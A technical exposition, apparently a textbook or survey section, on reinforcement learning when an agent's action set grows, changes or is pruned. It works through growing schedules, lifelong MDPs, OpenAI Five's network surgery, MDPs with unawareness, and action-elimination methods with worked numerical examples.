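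A cheaper option is to widen when progress stalls. Seyde and colleagues keep a moving average μ of the agent's returns and their standard deviation σ. When μ is positive, the set grows as soon as the current average return falls below

0.95 μ + 0.9 σ

With μ = 100 and σ = 10, the threshold is 104. An agent that now scores 110 is still improving and keeps its current actions, while one that scores 102 gets more. An agent that has never found any reward has μ = 0 and σ = 0, so its score is not below the threshold and it stays with the coarse set, where it has a better chance of finding reward. The formula fails if returns level off at μ with a standard deviation of less than about 5.6% of μ, because the threshold is then below the current score and the set never grows.

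This rule and a fixed schedule gave similar results under a light penalty on commands. Under a heavier penalty, the rule led to faster and more consistent learning.

*Modernising Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation for Embodied Semantic Scene Graph Generation* (Küble, Hüller and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test for when to add actions. Its agent explores simulated rooms for at most 40 steps per episode and records the objects it finds and how they relate to each other. Each action is a forward move of some length followed by a turn. The set grows from 16 actions to 48, 160 and finally 504, first by adding more move lengths and then by adding finer turning angles. Training lasts 1,000 blocks, and progress is measured by comparing the most recent 10 blocks with the earlier part of the last 50. The set grows when the share of objects found, the total reward and the episode length have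 all improved by less than 2%.

To protect against a badly timed test, each stage lasts at least 50 blocks and at most 250, regardless of the test result. The agent therefore has the full action set for 250 to 850 of the 1,000 blocks.

A schedule can remove actions as well as add them. Smith, Cao and Levine (2023), in *Grow Your Limits*, trained a four-legged robot to walk in the real world, where each fall wastes 5 to 10 seconds and may damage the machine. The limits on its joint angles widen a little at every step, while the robot learns to predict the result of its next movement. If a prediction is badly wrong, perhaps because the robot has walked onto a soft mattress, the limits shrink to 90% of their current size and then start growing again.

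These limits are also soft, meaning that the robot can exceed them but is penalized for it during training. Smith and colleagues found that hard limits did not work well for their robot. They compared their method with an earlier one that kept the robot's joints within a fixed narrow range. The fixed range let the robot quickly learn to walk but then limited its performance, while the robot with growing limits kept improving and ended up 1.4 times as fast. The researchers aimed for efficient learning and do not claim that widening the limits is safe.

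### When growth fails

A growing action set helps only if the first few actions are a good place to start. In most of the tasks Seyde and colleagues tested, the commands set forces, and the body's inertia smooths out abrupt changes. They also tested a robot arm whose commands set speeds directly. When it started with only two values per control, the arm did poorly until finer values became available. Starting with nine values and growing to 65 worked better, and it also outperformed staying at nine. Starting coarse still worked, but the designers had to know how coarse the first set could be.

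Starting a new action with its parent's value estimate can also mislead the agent. Suppose that a full push overshoots the goal and is worth little, while a half push would land exactly on it. The half push starts with the full push's low estimate, so the agent tries it only when it explores at random. With eight actions and ε = 0.1, that happens about once in 80 visits to the state. If a new action is instead worse than its parent, the inherited estimate does much less harm, because the agent soon tries the action, sees the poor result and lowers the estimate.

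Networks that share most of their weights between actions can produce plausible estimates for actions the agent has never tried. In a pendulum swing-up task, Seyde and colleagues saw sensible patterns in the estimates for actions that the mask still blocked. Such estimates are a useful starting point, but they are extrapolated from other actions, so the agent still needs to try the new ones to correct them.

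If new actions are added too late, the agent may no longer be exploring enough to try them. For example, a softmax policy with 160 actions might have settled on one, with a preference of 10 for that action and 0 for each of the others. If 344 new actions are then added with preferences of 0, the policy will choose any of them in only about 1.5% of its steps, and each one about once in 22,500 steps. If actions are added too early, the agent spreads its random moves over a large set before it has learned anything from the small one. Farquhar and colleagues guarded against this in StarCraft by keeping the agent on the smallest action set (level 0) for the first 5,000 updates, while ε fell from 1.0 to 0.55.

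To counter fading exploration, Küble and colleagues doubled the reward for keeping the policy varied each time the action set grew, then lowered it back to normal over 20 blocks. They tested growing sets with two kinds of policy. One picked a single action from the list of 504. The other covered the same moves by choosing the angle, the length and whether to stop separately. The table gives results for agents that could also sense depth, in rooms they had not seen in training.

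| | Objects found, full set throughout | Objects found, growing set | Moves without collision, full set throughout | Moves without collision, growing set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice from 504 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Separate choices | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Growing the action set made the single-choice policy worse on both measures. The share of objects it found fell from 0.92 to 0.86, which is weak evidence on its own because the standard deviations are between 0.14 and 0.19. But the policy also learned more slowly during training and collided more often. The policy with separate choices found about as many objects either way and moved slightly more safely with a growing set. The researchers think it moved more safely because the early stages rule out long moves, which are more likely to end in a collision.

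The two policies may differ because of how many new options each has to learn. When the set grows from 160 to 504 actions, the single-choice policy has to learn 344 new actions separately. The policy with separate choices has to learn only 16 new angles and one new length, and everything it knows about the other lengths still applies. The single-choice policy also lacked the features that mattered in StarCraft. It learned with PPO, which does not reuse old data, and its new actions did not inherit a value from a parent. Its schedule, mask and temporary push to explore did not make up for the time it had spent without the full set within 1,000 blocks.

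## Learning when new actions arrive unplanned

Designers who add actions on a schedule can build a network with every output it will need, or give each new action a parent. They cannot do either for actions that do not exist yet. A site that recommends tutorial videos keeps getting new ones, doctors get new medicines, and a robot may get a new gripper after years of use. The agent then has to learn what the new action does and when to use it, preferably without relearning everything else.

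### Why a network has no output for an action it has never seen

A typical network turns the state into a list of features x and keeps a separate list of weights w_a for each action a. The action's preference or estimated value is w_a · x, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. A network trained with five actions therefore has no weights for a sixth.

The designer can add a sixth list of weights for the new action, but past training has not shaped it. If these weights are all zero, the new action has a preference of 0 in every state, whether it would be excellent or disastrous there. If they are random, the preference varies from state to state in ways unrelated to how good the action is there. The agent can reuse the features, but it still needs trials to learn when the new action is worth taking.

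Tavakoli and colleagues' network takes the action as an input, so it can score any action with a suitable numerical description, such as an amount of force. A new video or medicine may come with only a label, in which case the agent needs another way to get a description.

### Describing actions by their effects

One solution is to derive the description from what the action does. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) models the problem as a lifelong Markov decision process (MDP). It begins with an ordinary MDP with no actions. New actions may arrive before any episode and then remain available. The states, rewards and effects of old actions stay the same. The agent does not know when the next actions will arrive or how many there will be.

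Each action corresponds to a point e in a vector space, which is simply a list of numbers. For a robot on a flat floor, the numbers could be how far the action moves it east and north. The agent sees only labels such as "action 17", never the points. The key assumption is that nearby points have similar effects:

‖P(·|s, e) − P(·|s, e′)‖₁ ≤ ρ ‖e − e′‖₁

The left side adds up the differences between the two actions' probabilities over all next states. The constant ρ limits how quickly effects can change from one point to the next. Rewards in this model depend only on the state, so two actions with the same transitions are equally good.

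The LAICA algorithm splits the policy into two parts. The first uses the state to select a point in an estimated version of the space. The second, a decoder, turns that point into one of the available actions. Only the decoder depends on the number of actions.

To train the decoder, the agent takes random actions and records the states before and after each one. Another network maps each pair of states to a point, and the decoder learns to predict the action from that point. Actions with similar effects therefore end up with nearby points. This training needs no rewards and usually takes far fewer samples than reinforcement learning.

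When new actions arrive, the designer adds weights for them to the decoder, and the agent repeats the random phase. It then keeps the decoder fixed and improves the first part of the policy with a policy gradient method. Suppose the policy has learned to select a north-east step in a corridor, and a new action moves the robot almost north-east. Once the decoder has learned this, the robot can use the new action in the corridor without having earned any reward with it. But during the random phase the agent tries new actions wherever it is, so the method is unsuitable if one of them might be catastrophic.

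### How much the missing actions can cost

Chandak and colleagues prove a limit on the pruning error, which here comes from actions that have not arrived yet. Let V*_all be the value of the best policy that could use every possible action, and V*_k the value of the best policy after the k-th change. Then, from the starting state:

V*_all − V*_k ≤ γ ρ ε_k R_max / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. The proof works only if ε_k is the greatest distance from any possible action to the nearest available one, but the definition printed in the paper uses only distances between available actions.

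The proof takes the best policy with all actions and replaces each action with the nearest available one. Each replacement changes the next-state probabilities by at most ρε_k in total. These changes build up over later steps, which gives one factor of 1/(1 − γ), and adding up the affected rewards gives the other. The best policy with the available actions must be at least as good as the policy with these replacements.

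If new actions keep arriving from every part of the space, ε_k shrinks to zero and so does the pruning error. For a finite number of actions, the bound on the loss can be very loose. With R_max = 1, ρε_k = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9, while values range from −10 to 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound rises to 99, while values range from −100 to 100. Once ρε_k exceeds about 0.02, the bound is larger than the width of that range.

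A second theorem allows for an imperfect decoder by adding its error, δ_k, to ρε_k. It still assumes that the agent finds the best policy the decoder permits. The researchers conclude that an agent can build on its old policy because the best achievable value will not fluctuate arbitrarily. But two policies with almost the same value can take completely different routes, so experiments have to test whether old knowledge helps.

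The researchers used three tasks. In the first, an agent moved through a maze using eight small thrusters that pointed in different directions. It could switch each one on or off, which gives 2⁸ = 256 actions. In the other two, the agent made recommendations to simulated users, choosing from 1,498 tutorial videos in one task and 1,843 tools in an editing program in the other. The researchers modelled the users' behaviour on records of real clicks. They split each action set at random into five groups and made one more group available at each change.

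Averaged over 10 runs, the better version of LAICA performed almost twice as well as either starting from scratch after each change or adding new outputs to the existing network. However, LAICA was already ahead before the first new actions arrived, because grouping similar actions also speeds up ordinary learning, so part of its lead did not come from adapting to change. The actions were also split at random, which made the new ones likely to resemble the old ones. The researchers do not expect the method to work well for unrelated actions, such as videos on a completely new topic.

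### Using new actions without retraining

LAICA has to try a new action before it can place it among the others. If someone observes the action elsewhere first, the agent may be able to use it immediately. Jain, Szot and Lim (2020) tested this in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* with a physics puzzle called CREATE, where an agent places tools such as cannons and trampolines to guide a ball to a goal. CREATE has 2,111 tools, and about half were for training.

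For each tool, the researchers recorded how a test ball moved when it hit the tool from various directions and speeds. A network compressed each tool's recordings into a list of numbers. The policy scored each available tool from these numbers and the current state, and a softmax turned the scores into probabilities. The same scoring function works for any number of tools.

An agent trained on a fixed set of tools can come to rely on a few of them. Jain and colleagues therefore gave the agent a random selection of tools in each episode, rewarded it for varying its choices, and kept the version of the agent that did best with a separate set of tools. Without the random selections, agents did better with the training tools but worse with new ones.

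On one task, an agent trained from scratch on the new tools needed about 3 million steps to match the score the prepared agent reached without retraining. An ordinary network that kept its earlier layers but got a new final layer needed more than 1 million steps. Performance fell gradually as the new tools became less similar to the old ones. Agents trained on other classes of tool still had reasonable success with fans and conveyor belts, but the gap between training and test performance was wider.

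The researchers also tried a policy that outputs a point and takes the action nearest to it. It did worse than a policy that scores each action, probably because the distance between two descriptions does not measure how useful the actions are for the task. LAICA's policy also outputs a point, but its decoder learns how to match points to actions instead of using distance alone.

Someone has to collect the observations that make retraining unnecessary. This could be an advantage for a dangerous tool, since people could test it where it harms nobody, but the results help only if the tool behaves the same way in the real task.

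### Adding actions to an agent in the middle of training

Large projects have a more practical version of the problem, because retraining after every change costs too much. OpenAI Five, a system that played the five-on-five video game Dota 2, beat the world champions in April 2019. The game's publisher released new versions during the system's ten months of training, and the team adopted one of them eight days before that match. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe making more than twenty changes to the running system, a process they call "surgery".

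The aim of surgery is to change the network's size without changing its behaviour. When the researchers added units to a layer, they gave them random incoming weights but set the outgoing weights to zero. If an old unit outputs 2 with an outgoing weight of 0.5 and a new one outputs 7 with an outgoing weight of 0, the next layer still receives 1. Training can later change the zero weights if the new units are useful.

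This trick cannot keep behaviour exactly the same once the agent starts using a new action. One such action was "buyback", which spends gold to revive a dead hero immediately. Buyback was already part of the game, but a script, rather than the network, had decided when to use it. When the researchers gave the network full control all at once, it used buyback worse than the script had. The agent then changed its whole strategy to suit games in which both teams misused buyback, and its skill dropped significantly.

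They solved this by slowly raising the share of training games that allowed the new action from 0% to 100%, much as Farquhar and colleagues' mixing parameter phases in a new level. If the agent's skill rating fell, they went back and tried a slower increase.

Surgery preserved the agent's skill through each change, but training through those changes may still have made the final agent worse. Berner and colleagues later trained a second agent from scratch in the final version of the game. It used about 20% as much computing power as OpenAI Five and won over 98% of their games. The second agent also had the final code and better-chosen training settings from the start, so the result does not show that adding actions caused the difference. The researchers needed the first run to develop that code and find those settings. They estimate that restarting after each major surgery would have lengthened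 the project from 10 months to 40.

### When the agent has to search for its actions

In all these cases, someone tells the agent that a new action exists. A person playing a video game without instructions, by contrast, may have to press keys at random to find out what the character can do. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) models this by giving the agent an extra "explore" action, which may reveal an action it did not know about. The discovery probability D(j, t) is the chance that the t-th attempt succeeds when j actions remain undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed.

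Suppose that one action remains and that D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, and so on. The probability that the first T attempts all fail is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(T + 1)²) = (T + 2) / (2(T + 1))

The probability that the agent has still not found the action is 0.75 after one attempt and 0.5005 after 1,000, and it never falls to 0.5. The agent's chance of finding the action therefore never exceeds one half, however long it searches, even if it knows exactly how much reward the action would bring.

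If D(1, t) is 1/(t + 1) instead, the chance of success also shrinks towards zero, but the probability of failing 1,000 times in a row is only 1/1,001. The difference comes from the sum of the discovery probabilities. The probability that T attempts all fail is at most e raised to the power −(D(1, 1) + … + D(1, T)), so it goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum stays finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, the probability of never finding the action is positive.

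Halpern and colleagues assume that there are at least two states, that no attempt to discover an action is certain to succeed, and that an undiscovered action could bring more reward than any known one. They prove that if the sum of D(1, t) over all t is finite, no algorithm can guarantee a reward within a certain fixed distance of the best possible, even if the agent knows how many actions exist. If the sum is infinite, an algorithm called URMAX learns to do almost as well as possible.

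The speed of learning depends on how fast the sum grows. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) explain in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* that the agent can learn in polynomial time exactly when the sum over T attempts is at least m₁ ln T + m₂ for some constants m₁ > 0 and m₂. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as the number of states and the required accuracy.

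URMAX treats every action it has not tried often enough as if it led to the highest possible reward, which always encourages the agent to explore. A later version of *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) also gives a rule for when to stop searching. In each state, the agent explores until the discovery probabilities D(1, t) sum to ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 100 states, δ = 0.05 and a constant discovery probability of 0.01, the agent stops searching in a state after 899 attempts.

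These guarantees have little direct use for a real robot. With 100 states, rewards of at most 1, a required accuracy of 0.1 and a policy that needs 10 steps to approach its average reward, URMAX tries each action in a state, including stepping into the lava, over 60 trillion times before it marks the action as known. It also requires D in advance, but people who don't know which actions remain undiscovered can rarely say how likely they are to find one.

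### Is a new combination of old actions a new action?

For robotics, Rong and colleagues define an action as a whole sequence of basic movements, such as a stride. With b basic movements and up to L time slices, there are b + b² + … + b^L sequences, or about 10²⁰ when b = 10 and L = 20. A robot that tests sequences at random has the same probability of discovery on every attempt, so the sum of these probabilities over all attempts is infinite and the problem is learnable under the theorem. But if only one sequence works, the robot needs about 5 × 10²⁰ attempts for a 99% chance of finding it.

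The robot could physically perform all of these sequences from the beginning, but it does not know which are useful. A useful sequence changes the state without destroying the robot or leaving it out of control. If the robot can already choose every basic movement separately, adding a sequence as a single action does not raise the best possible value, provided that rewards and discounting still count each movement. The added action can only affect learning, for example by making a long stride as easy to try as a twitch.

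The answer changes if the agent cannot choose the basic movements separately. In one of Jain and colleagues' tasks, an agent crosses a grid using skills that each consist of five moves up, down, left or right. The agent gets only some of the 4⁵ = 1,024 possible skills. A new skill uses the same four moves, but it may take the agent through a gap in the lava that it could not get through with the skills it already had.

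Movements made at the same time can also combine into a new one. In Chandak and colleagues' maze, firing two thrusters together moves the agent diagonally, while firing them one after the other takes two steps and may run it into a wall. Yet many of the 256 combinations of the eight thrusters are duplicates, because opposite thrusters cancel out. If all eight are equally strong, the combinations produce only 81 different movements, so an action with a new label can have the same effect as an old one.

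If the agent's existing actions could already produce the same effect as a new action, with the same reward, the new action may change how fast the agent learns but not how well it could do. Otherwise, the new action may raise the best possible value, and it may also let the agent cause harm that it couldn't cause before.

### When actions also disappear

Actions can also disappear, for instance when a robot loses a finger. Chandak and colleagues expected their method to handle this but did not test it. In *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method on removed actions. They also measured forgetting by checking whether an agent that has adapted to a new action set can still perform well with an old one.

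The AACL method also learns a decoder from the effects of random actions. It adds decoder outputs for new actions and masks the outputs of removed ones. A penalty discourages changes to the decoder weights that mattered most for earlier action sets.

The researchers trained agents on simple grid tasks with sets of three, five and seven actions, in that order or in reverse, for 3 million steps each. They then tested each agent with all three sets. The table shows average returns over 10 runs. For comparison, an agent with access to all three sets throughout training scored 0.94.

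| Method | Growing set | Shrinking set |
|---|---|---|
| AACL | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Continued training without special measures | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Replaying old experience (CLEAR) | 0.73 | 0.11 |

Continued training did nearly as well as AACL when the action set grew, but fell much further behind when it shrank. The agents in the second column finished training with three actions but were tested with all seven again. The best possible return with seven actions is at least as high as with three, so their low scores come from learning errors. Pan and colleagues suggest that removing actions can change the best policy so much that the agent loses what it had learned.

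In harder games, AACL fell much further short of an agent with constant access to all the action sets. In Bigfish, where the agent has to eat smaller fish and avoid larger ones, AACL scored 10.0 with a shrinking set, compared with 3.0 for continued training and 24.8 for the agent with constant access. In the shooting game Atlantis, AACL again did best of the methods that had to adapt, but its score of 32,818 was only 11% of the constant-access agent's 296,949.

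## Removing actions that the evidence shows to be inferior

In the AACL experiments, actions disappeared whether or not the agent still needed them. In elimination, by contrast, an agent stops considering an action in some state because it has evidence that the action is not optimal there. If the evidence is right, elimination causes no pruning error, since no optimal policy uses the removed action in that state. It can also reduce the learning error, since the agent spends its trials on the remaining actions. The evidence may come from a calculation, the agent's own trials, error messages or old records, and some of these are much more reliable than others.

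### A test from the 1960s

Elimination began in planning, where the designer knows all the transition probabilities and rewards and a computer only has to calculate the best policy. The standard method, value iteration, works out the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for every state, uses the results as new estimates and repeats. MacQueen (1965), in *A Modified Dynamic Programming Method for Markovian Decision Problems*, showed that each of these sweeps also provides upper and lower bounds on the optimal values. If v is the current estimate and one sweep changes it by at least L and at most U in every state, then

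v(s) + L/(1 − γ) ≤ V*(s) ≤ v(s) + U/(1 − γ)

For example, if γ = 0.9 and a sweep raises every estimate by between 0.9 and 1.0, the optimal values are between 9 and 10 above the estimates before the sweep. MacQueen tested these bounds on a standard problem about when to replace a car. After 25 sweeps, the bounds were within 1.3% of the optimal values, while the ordinary estimate was still 40.5% too low.

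MacQueen then used the bounds to discard actions in a 1967 letter, *A Test for Suboptimal Actions in Markovian Decision Problems*. An action cannot be optimal in a state if its value, calculated from the upper bounds on the next states' values, is below the lower bound on the current state's value. The bounds are certain, so the planner can discard the action permanently. On the car problem, this test reduced the computation by at least 75%.

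Planning algorithms still use this test. A version in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts from estimates that are all within ε of the optimal values. It discards an action if its one-step lookahead value is more than ε(1 + γ) below the estimate for the current state. The threshold is ε(1 + γ) because the current state's estimate can be off by up to ε and the discounted estimates for the next states by up to γε. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.19.

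### Bounds from trial and error

A learning agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so its bounds come from trials and can be wrong. *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2006) gives the agent an upper and a lower bound on each Q value, wide enough that all of them hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent removes an action from a state when that action's upper bound is below the highest lower bound of any action in the state.

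Suppose three actions have estimated values of 10 ± 1, 8 ± 1.5 and 7 ± 1. The first is worth at least 9. The third is worth at most 8, so the agent removes it. The second could be worth as much as 9.5, so the agent keeps it. If more trials narrow its range to 8 ± 0.8, its upper bound drops to 8.8 and the agent removes it too.

Even-Dar and colleagues first studied problems with a single state, known as multi-armed bandits. Suppose there are n actions, with rewards between 0 and 1, and the agent has tried each remaining action t times. It removes every action whose average reward is at least 2α behind the best average, where

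α = √(ln(c n t² / δ) / t)

and c is a constant greater than 4. With ten actions, c = 5 and δ = 0.05, an action has to be behind by 0.80 after 100 trials of each, 0.29 after 1,000 and 0.10 after 10,000. The t² is there because the agent repeats the test after every round of trials, and the bounds have to hold every time.

The number of trials needed to remove an action grows roughly as 1/Δ², where Δ is how much worse the action is than the best one. An action that is worse by 0.1 takes about 25 times as many trials to remove as one that is worse by 0.5, so elimination saves the most trials on clearly bad actions.

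If an action within ε of the best is good enough, the agent can use a method called median elimination, which drops the worse half of the actions in each round. The number of trials it needs grows as

(n/ε²) ln(1/δ)

and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Trying all actions equally often and picking the best average needs a number that grows as (n/ε²) ln(n/δ), which is worse when n is very large. But the constants matter. With ten actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the simple method takes about 2,400 trials per action by the paper's formula, while the first round of median elimination alone takes about 30,600. Median elimination may also drop the best action, since it only guarantees that a nearly optimal one survives.

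With many states, the bounds on an action depend on the bounds of the states it leads to. The Q-learning version keeps one table of upper estimates and one of lower estimates, and tries only actions that pass the test. It stops when the gap between the two estimates is less than

ε(1 − γ)/2

for every remaining action in every state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy it returns is then within ε of optimal. The gap has to be this small because a policy based on slightly wrong estimates can make a small mistake at every step, and these losses add up.

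Meeting this condition can take an extremely long time. With 100 states, four actions, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the gap must fall below 0.005. Under the paper's bounds for agents that learn a model of the environment, an agent that tries every action in every state equally often needs more than 100 billion trials of each.

The experiments were far shorter and still showed a benefit. On random problems with 20 states and 50 actions, Q-learning with elimination needed about half as many samples as ordinary Q-learning to reach the same accuracy when each action could lead to only three states, and about 40% fewer when an action could lead to any state. In another test, the agent decided which data packets to admit to a short queue. Elimination led to better decisions than ε-greedy exploration with the best ε tried, and the results varied less between runs. For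 this test, the researchers started the upper and lower estimates close together and allowed elimination only after a period of exploration, so their guarantee does not strictly apply.

### Learning from error messages

Tables of bounds are impractical when each state is a passage of text. *Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the replies that text adventure games give to typed commands. For example, if a player tries to climb a tree where there is none, the game replies that there are no trees to climb. The researchers turned such replies into an elimination signal, which is 1 if the command failed in this way and 0 otherwise. The signal arrives immediately, while a reward may come many steps later, so the agent can learn which commands fail before it learns which ones are useful.

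Their system, the Action-Elimination Deep Q-Network (AE-DQN), has two neural networks. One estimates Q values. The other learns to predict the elimination signal, and its last layer turns each state into a list of features x. For each action, the agent then fits a linear model θ · x that predicts the signal from these features. This part is a linear contextual bandit, meaning that it predicts an immediate result and ignores later steps. The agent removes an action from a state if

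θ · x − √(β xᵀV⁻¹x) > ℓ

The square root is a margin for uncertainty. The matrix V summarises the states in which the agent has tried the action, so the margin is small in states that resemble them. The threshold ℓ is the highest average signal that a valid action can have. The Zork experiments used β = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.6.

Suppose a command fails every time the agent tries it in one state, where x has length 1. V starts as the identity matrix, and each trial adds xxᵀ to it. After n failures, the prediction is n/(n + 1) and the margin is √(0.5/(n + 1)). After six failures, the left side of the test is 0.86 − 0.27 = 0.59, so the agent keeps the command. After seven, it is 0.875 − 0.25 = 0.625, so the agent removes it. In a state that shares no features with this one, the prediction is 0 and the margin is 0.71, so the command is still available there.

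Zahavy and colleagues prove that Q-learning with this test converges on the optimal values of all valid actions with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the expected signal is an exact linear function of the features, and that it is at most ℓ for valid actions and at least some higher number u for invalid ones. No optimal policy may use an invalid action. The agent must also keep trying every action it has not removed, and the underlying version of Q-learning must converge when it does. The agent then tries each invalid action in a state at most

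4β_t/(u − ℓ)² + 1

times, where β_t is the value of β that the theory requires after t steps. This number grows only logarithmically with t, and it stays finite if the signal has no noise. A clear signal helps a lot. With ℓ = 0.4 and u = 0.6, the first term is 16 times as large as with ℓ = 0.1 and u = 0.9.

AE-DQN does not fully meet these conditions. Its features change as the network learns, so the agent must refit the linear models periodically, and β is a fixed number that the researchers chose. The support for the full system therefore comes from experiments.

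### Zork, then and now

The main test was Zork, a text adventure from the late 1970s with a maximum score of 350. In one part of the game, the agent had to find a troll and could choose from 215 commands, 200 of which were for taking objects. AE-DQN did about as well as an agent given only 35 relevant commands.

In the full game of Zork, after a million training steps, AE-DQN scored 39 points when choosing among 131 commands and 16 when choosing among 1,227. These figures average the best score from each of five runs. After two million steps, the scores were 44 and 16. The best earlier agents had scored 13.5 with about 150 commands and 8.8 with about 500. Each episode ended after 200 steps, and even a perfect player needs about 350 to finish the game, so no agent could have reached the maximum score.

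The researchers took the 131 commands from a tutorial for solving the game. The larger set combined 19 verbs with 62 objects and added 49 other commands. The elimination signal only identifies commands that the game rejects, but it also accepts many commands that achieve nothing. The tutorial leaves out both kinds, which probably explains much of the difference between 39 and 16.

Text-game agents have since improved. Gerrits (2026), in *Playing With AI*, let several language models play Zork for up to 500 moves without training them on it, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75 points. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, in September 2026. It played through a text terminal, could consult the game's source code, and won on its third attempt. These models write their own commands and may have read walkthroughs in training,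 so their scores are weak evidence of how well elimination works.

### Pruning with recorded data

Sometimes an agent has to learn from records because trying actions would be dangerous. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (Shirali, Schubert and Alaa, 2023) used records of 20,912 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the agent could choose one of five doses of fluid and one of five doses of a drug that raises blood pressure, which made 25 possible combinations. The main reward was 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 otherwise.

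That reward, survival, is known only at the end. Measures such as an organ-failure score and blood lactate are available much earlier, but they predict survival imperfectly, and nobody knows how much weight to give each. The researchers therefore used them only to remove options. Their method learns each treatment's value on each measure and samples many ways of weighting the measures. For each weighting, it draws a treatment at random, favouring those with high values. It makes at least 75 draws and keeps every treatment drawn. With 75 draws, a treatment with a 0.05 probability per draw is kept about 98% of the time, and one with a 0.001 probability about 7% of the time. A second agent then learns from survival alone, using only the remaining treatments.

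The researchers could not test the resulting policies on patients, so they checked how often the treatment a physician had chosen was still available after pruning. The last column below gives how often it would still be available if the same number of treatments were kept at random.

| Treatments left, out of 25 | Physicians' choices kept | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|
| 19.7 | 94.7% | 79% |
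| 11.6 | 83.3% | 46% |
| 4.1 | 49.4% | 16% |

The middle setting cut the options to less than half while keeping five in six of the physicians' choices, which is much better than chance. But as Shirali and colleagues point out, nobody knows the best policy. Their measure penalises the method for removing a treatment that a physician chose by mistake, and it doesn't detect the removal of a better treatment that no physician tried. The measure is also an average, so a method could score well and still remove the right treatment for most patients with an unusual condition.

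The method also lowers the estimated value of treatments that are rare in the records, so it may remove some because physicians avoided them, even if they are not inferior. Most of the removed treatments were extreme doses or odd combinations, such as little fluid with a high dose of the drug. These are plausible candidates for removal, but they are probably also among the treatments with the least data.

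The researchers also estimated how well each policy would do by giving more weight to recorded stays in which physicians had acted as the policy would. The strictest pruning, which removed half of the physicians' choices, had the highest estimate, 66 with a standard error of 19, compared with about 52 for the physicians. This is weak evidence of an improvement. Clearer evidence comes from two simulators, one of them a simple model of sepsis, where the researchers could run the policies. Agents with pruned actions did better there than agents that learned from the final outcome alone.

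Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, offer a rule that can prove an action inferior without any data. The designer has to know the rewards and which states each action can lead to, but not how likely each one is. The rule uses two values for each state. The worst-case value W(s) is what the agent can secure even if every transition goes as badly as possible. The best-case value B(s) is what it could get if every transition went as well as possible. It removes action a from state s if

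W(s) > R(s, a) + γ max B(s′)

where the maximum covers every state s′ that the action can lead to. In one of the paper's examples, with γ = 0.95, an action leads towards states where the agent loses 10 at every step forever, which is worth −200. Even with the best possible luck, this action is worth only about −182. The agent can secure 0 by choosing differently, so the action can go.

The researchers used this rule to help an agent improve on an existing policy with a fixed dataset. In two of their five test environments, a taxi task and Pac-Man, it reduced the data needed by up to a factor of 100. In the other three, it removed no actions. The rule is very cautious because it compares an action's best case with the alternatives' worst case, so it removes few actions. A sharper version, which works directly with the unknown probabilities, was impractical. One program took six hours to establish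 that one action could not be removed from one state, and another had not finished after 12 hours.

### When the agent removes the best action

If elimination removed only inferior actions, it would have no drawback beyond the trials needed to identify them. Removing only inferior actions depends first on valid bounds. If an action's true value is at most its upper bound, and that upper bound is below a lower bound on the value of the state, the action cannot be optimal. The agent can therefore remove the best action only if some bound is wrong, which may happen in up to 5% of runs when δ = 0.05. It may happen much more often if the bounds are too narrow, as they can easily be with a neural network.

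An agent that wrongly removes an action cannot discover the error, because it never tries that action again. Suppose that action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while B always gives 0.5. If the agent carelessly removes A whenever its first three tries all give 0, it will do so in 6.4% of runs. In those runs, its estimate for A stays at 0, and it loses an average of 0.1 per step after the removal, or 100,000 over a million steps. Averaged over all runs, the loss is about 6,400. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 that has learned that A is better loses only about 5,000 over a million steps, because it still picks B in 5% of them.

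In a problem with several states, one wrong removal can lead to others. Suppose the best action in a room is worth 10 and the second best is worth 5. If the agent removes the best action, entering the room appears to be worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 instead of 9. An alternative worth 6 now looks better, so the agent may also remove the action that leads into the room. Restoring the best action inside the room will not help until the agent can enter the room again.

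A learned rule can also remove too many actions because its training favours keeping few. Sun and Wang (2022), in *Toward Causal-Aware RL*, train a network to select which controls matter in each state, penalising it for every control it keeps. If the penalty is large from the start, such a network tends to discard useful controls, so Sun and Wang raise the penalty gradually from zero.

The bounds also assume that the environment stays the same. If a blocked road reopens, the old trials are out of date, but the agent has stopped collecting new ones. Adding actions causes a similar problem. An agent that cannot unlock doors may correctly decide that picking up a key wastes a step. If it later gains the action "unlock", picking up the key may become optimal. Adding actions cannot lower the optimal value, so old lower bounds remain valid, but old upper bounds may be too low. An agent that adds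 and removes actions therefore needs to recheck its earlier eliminations after each addition.

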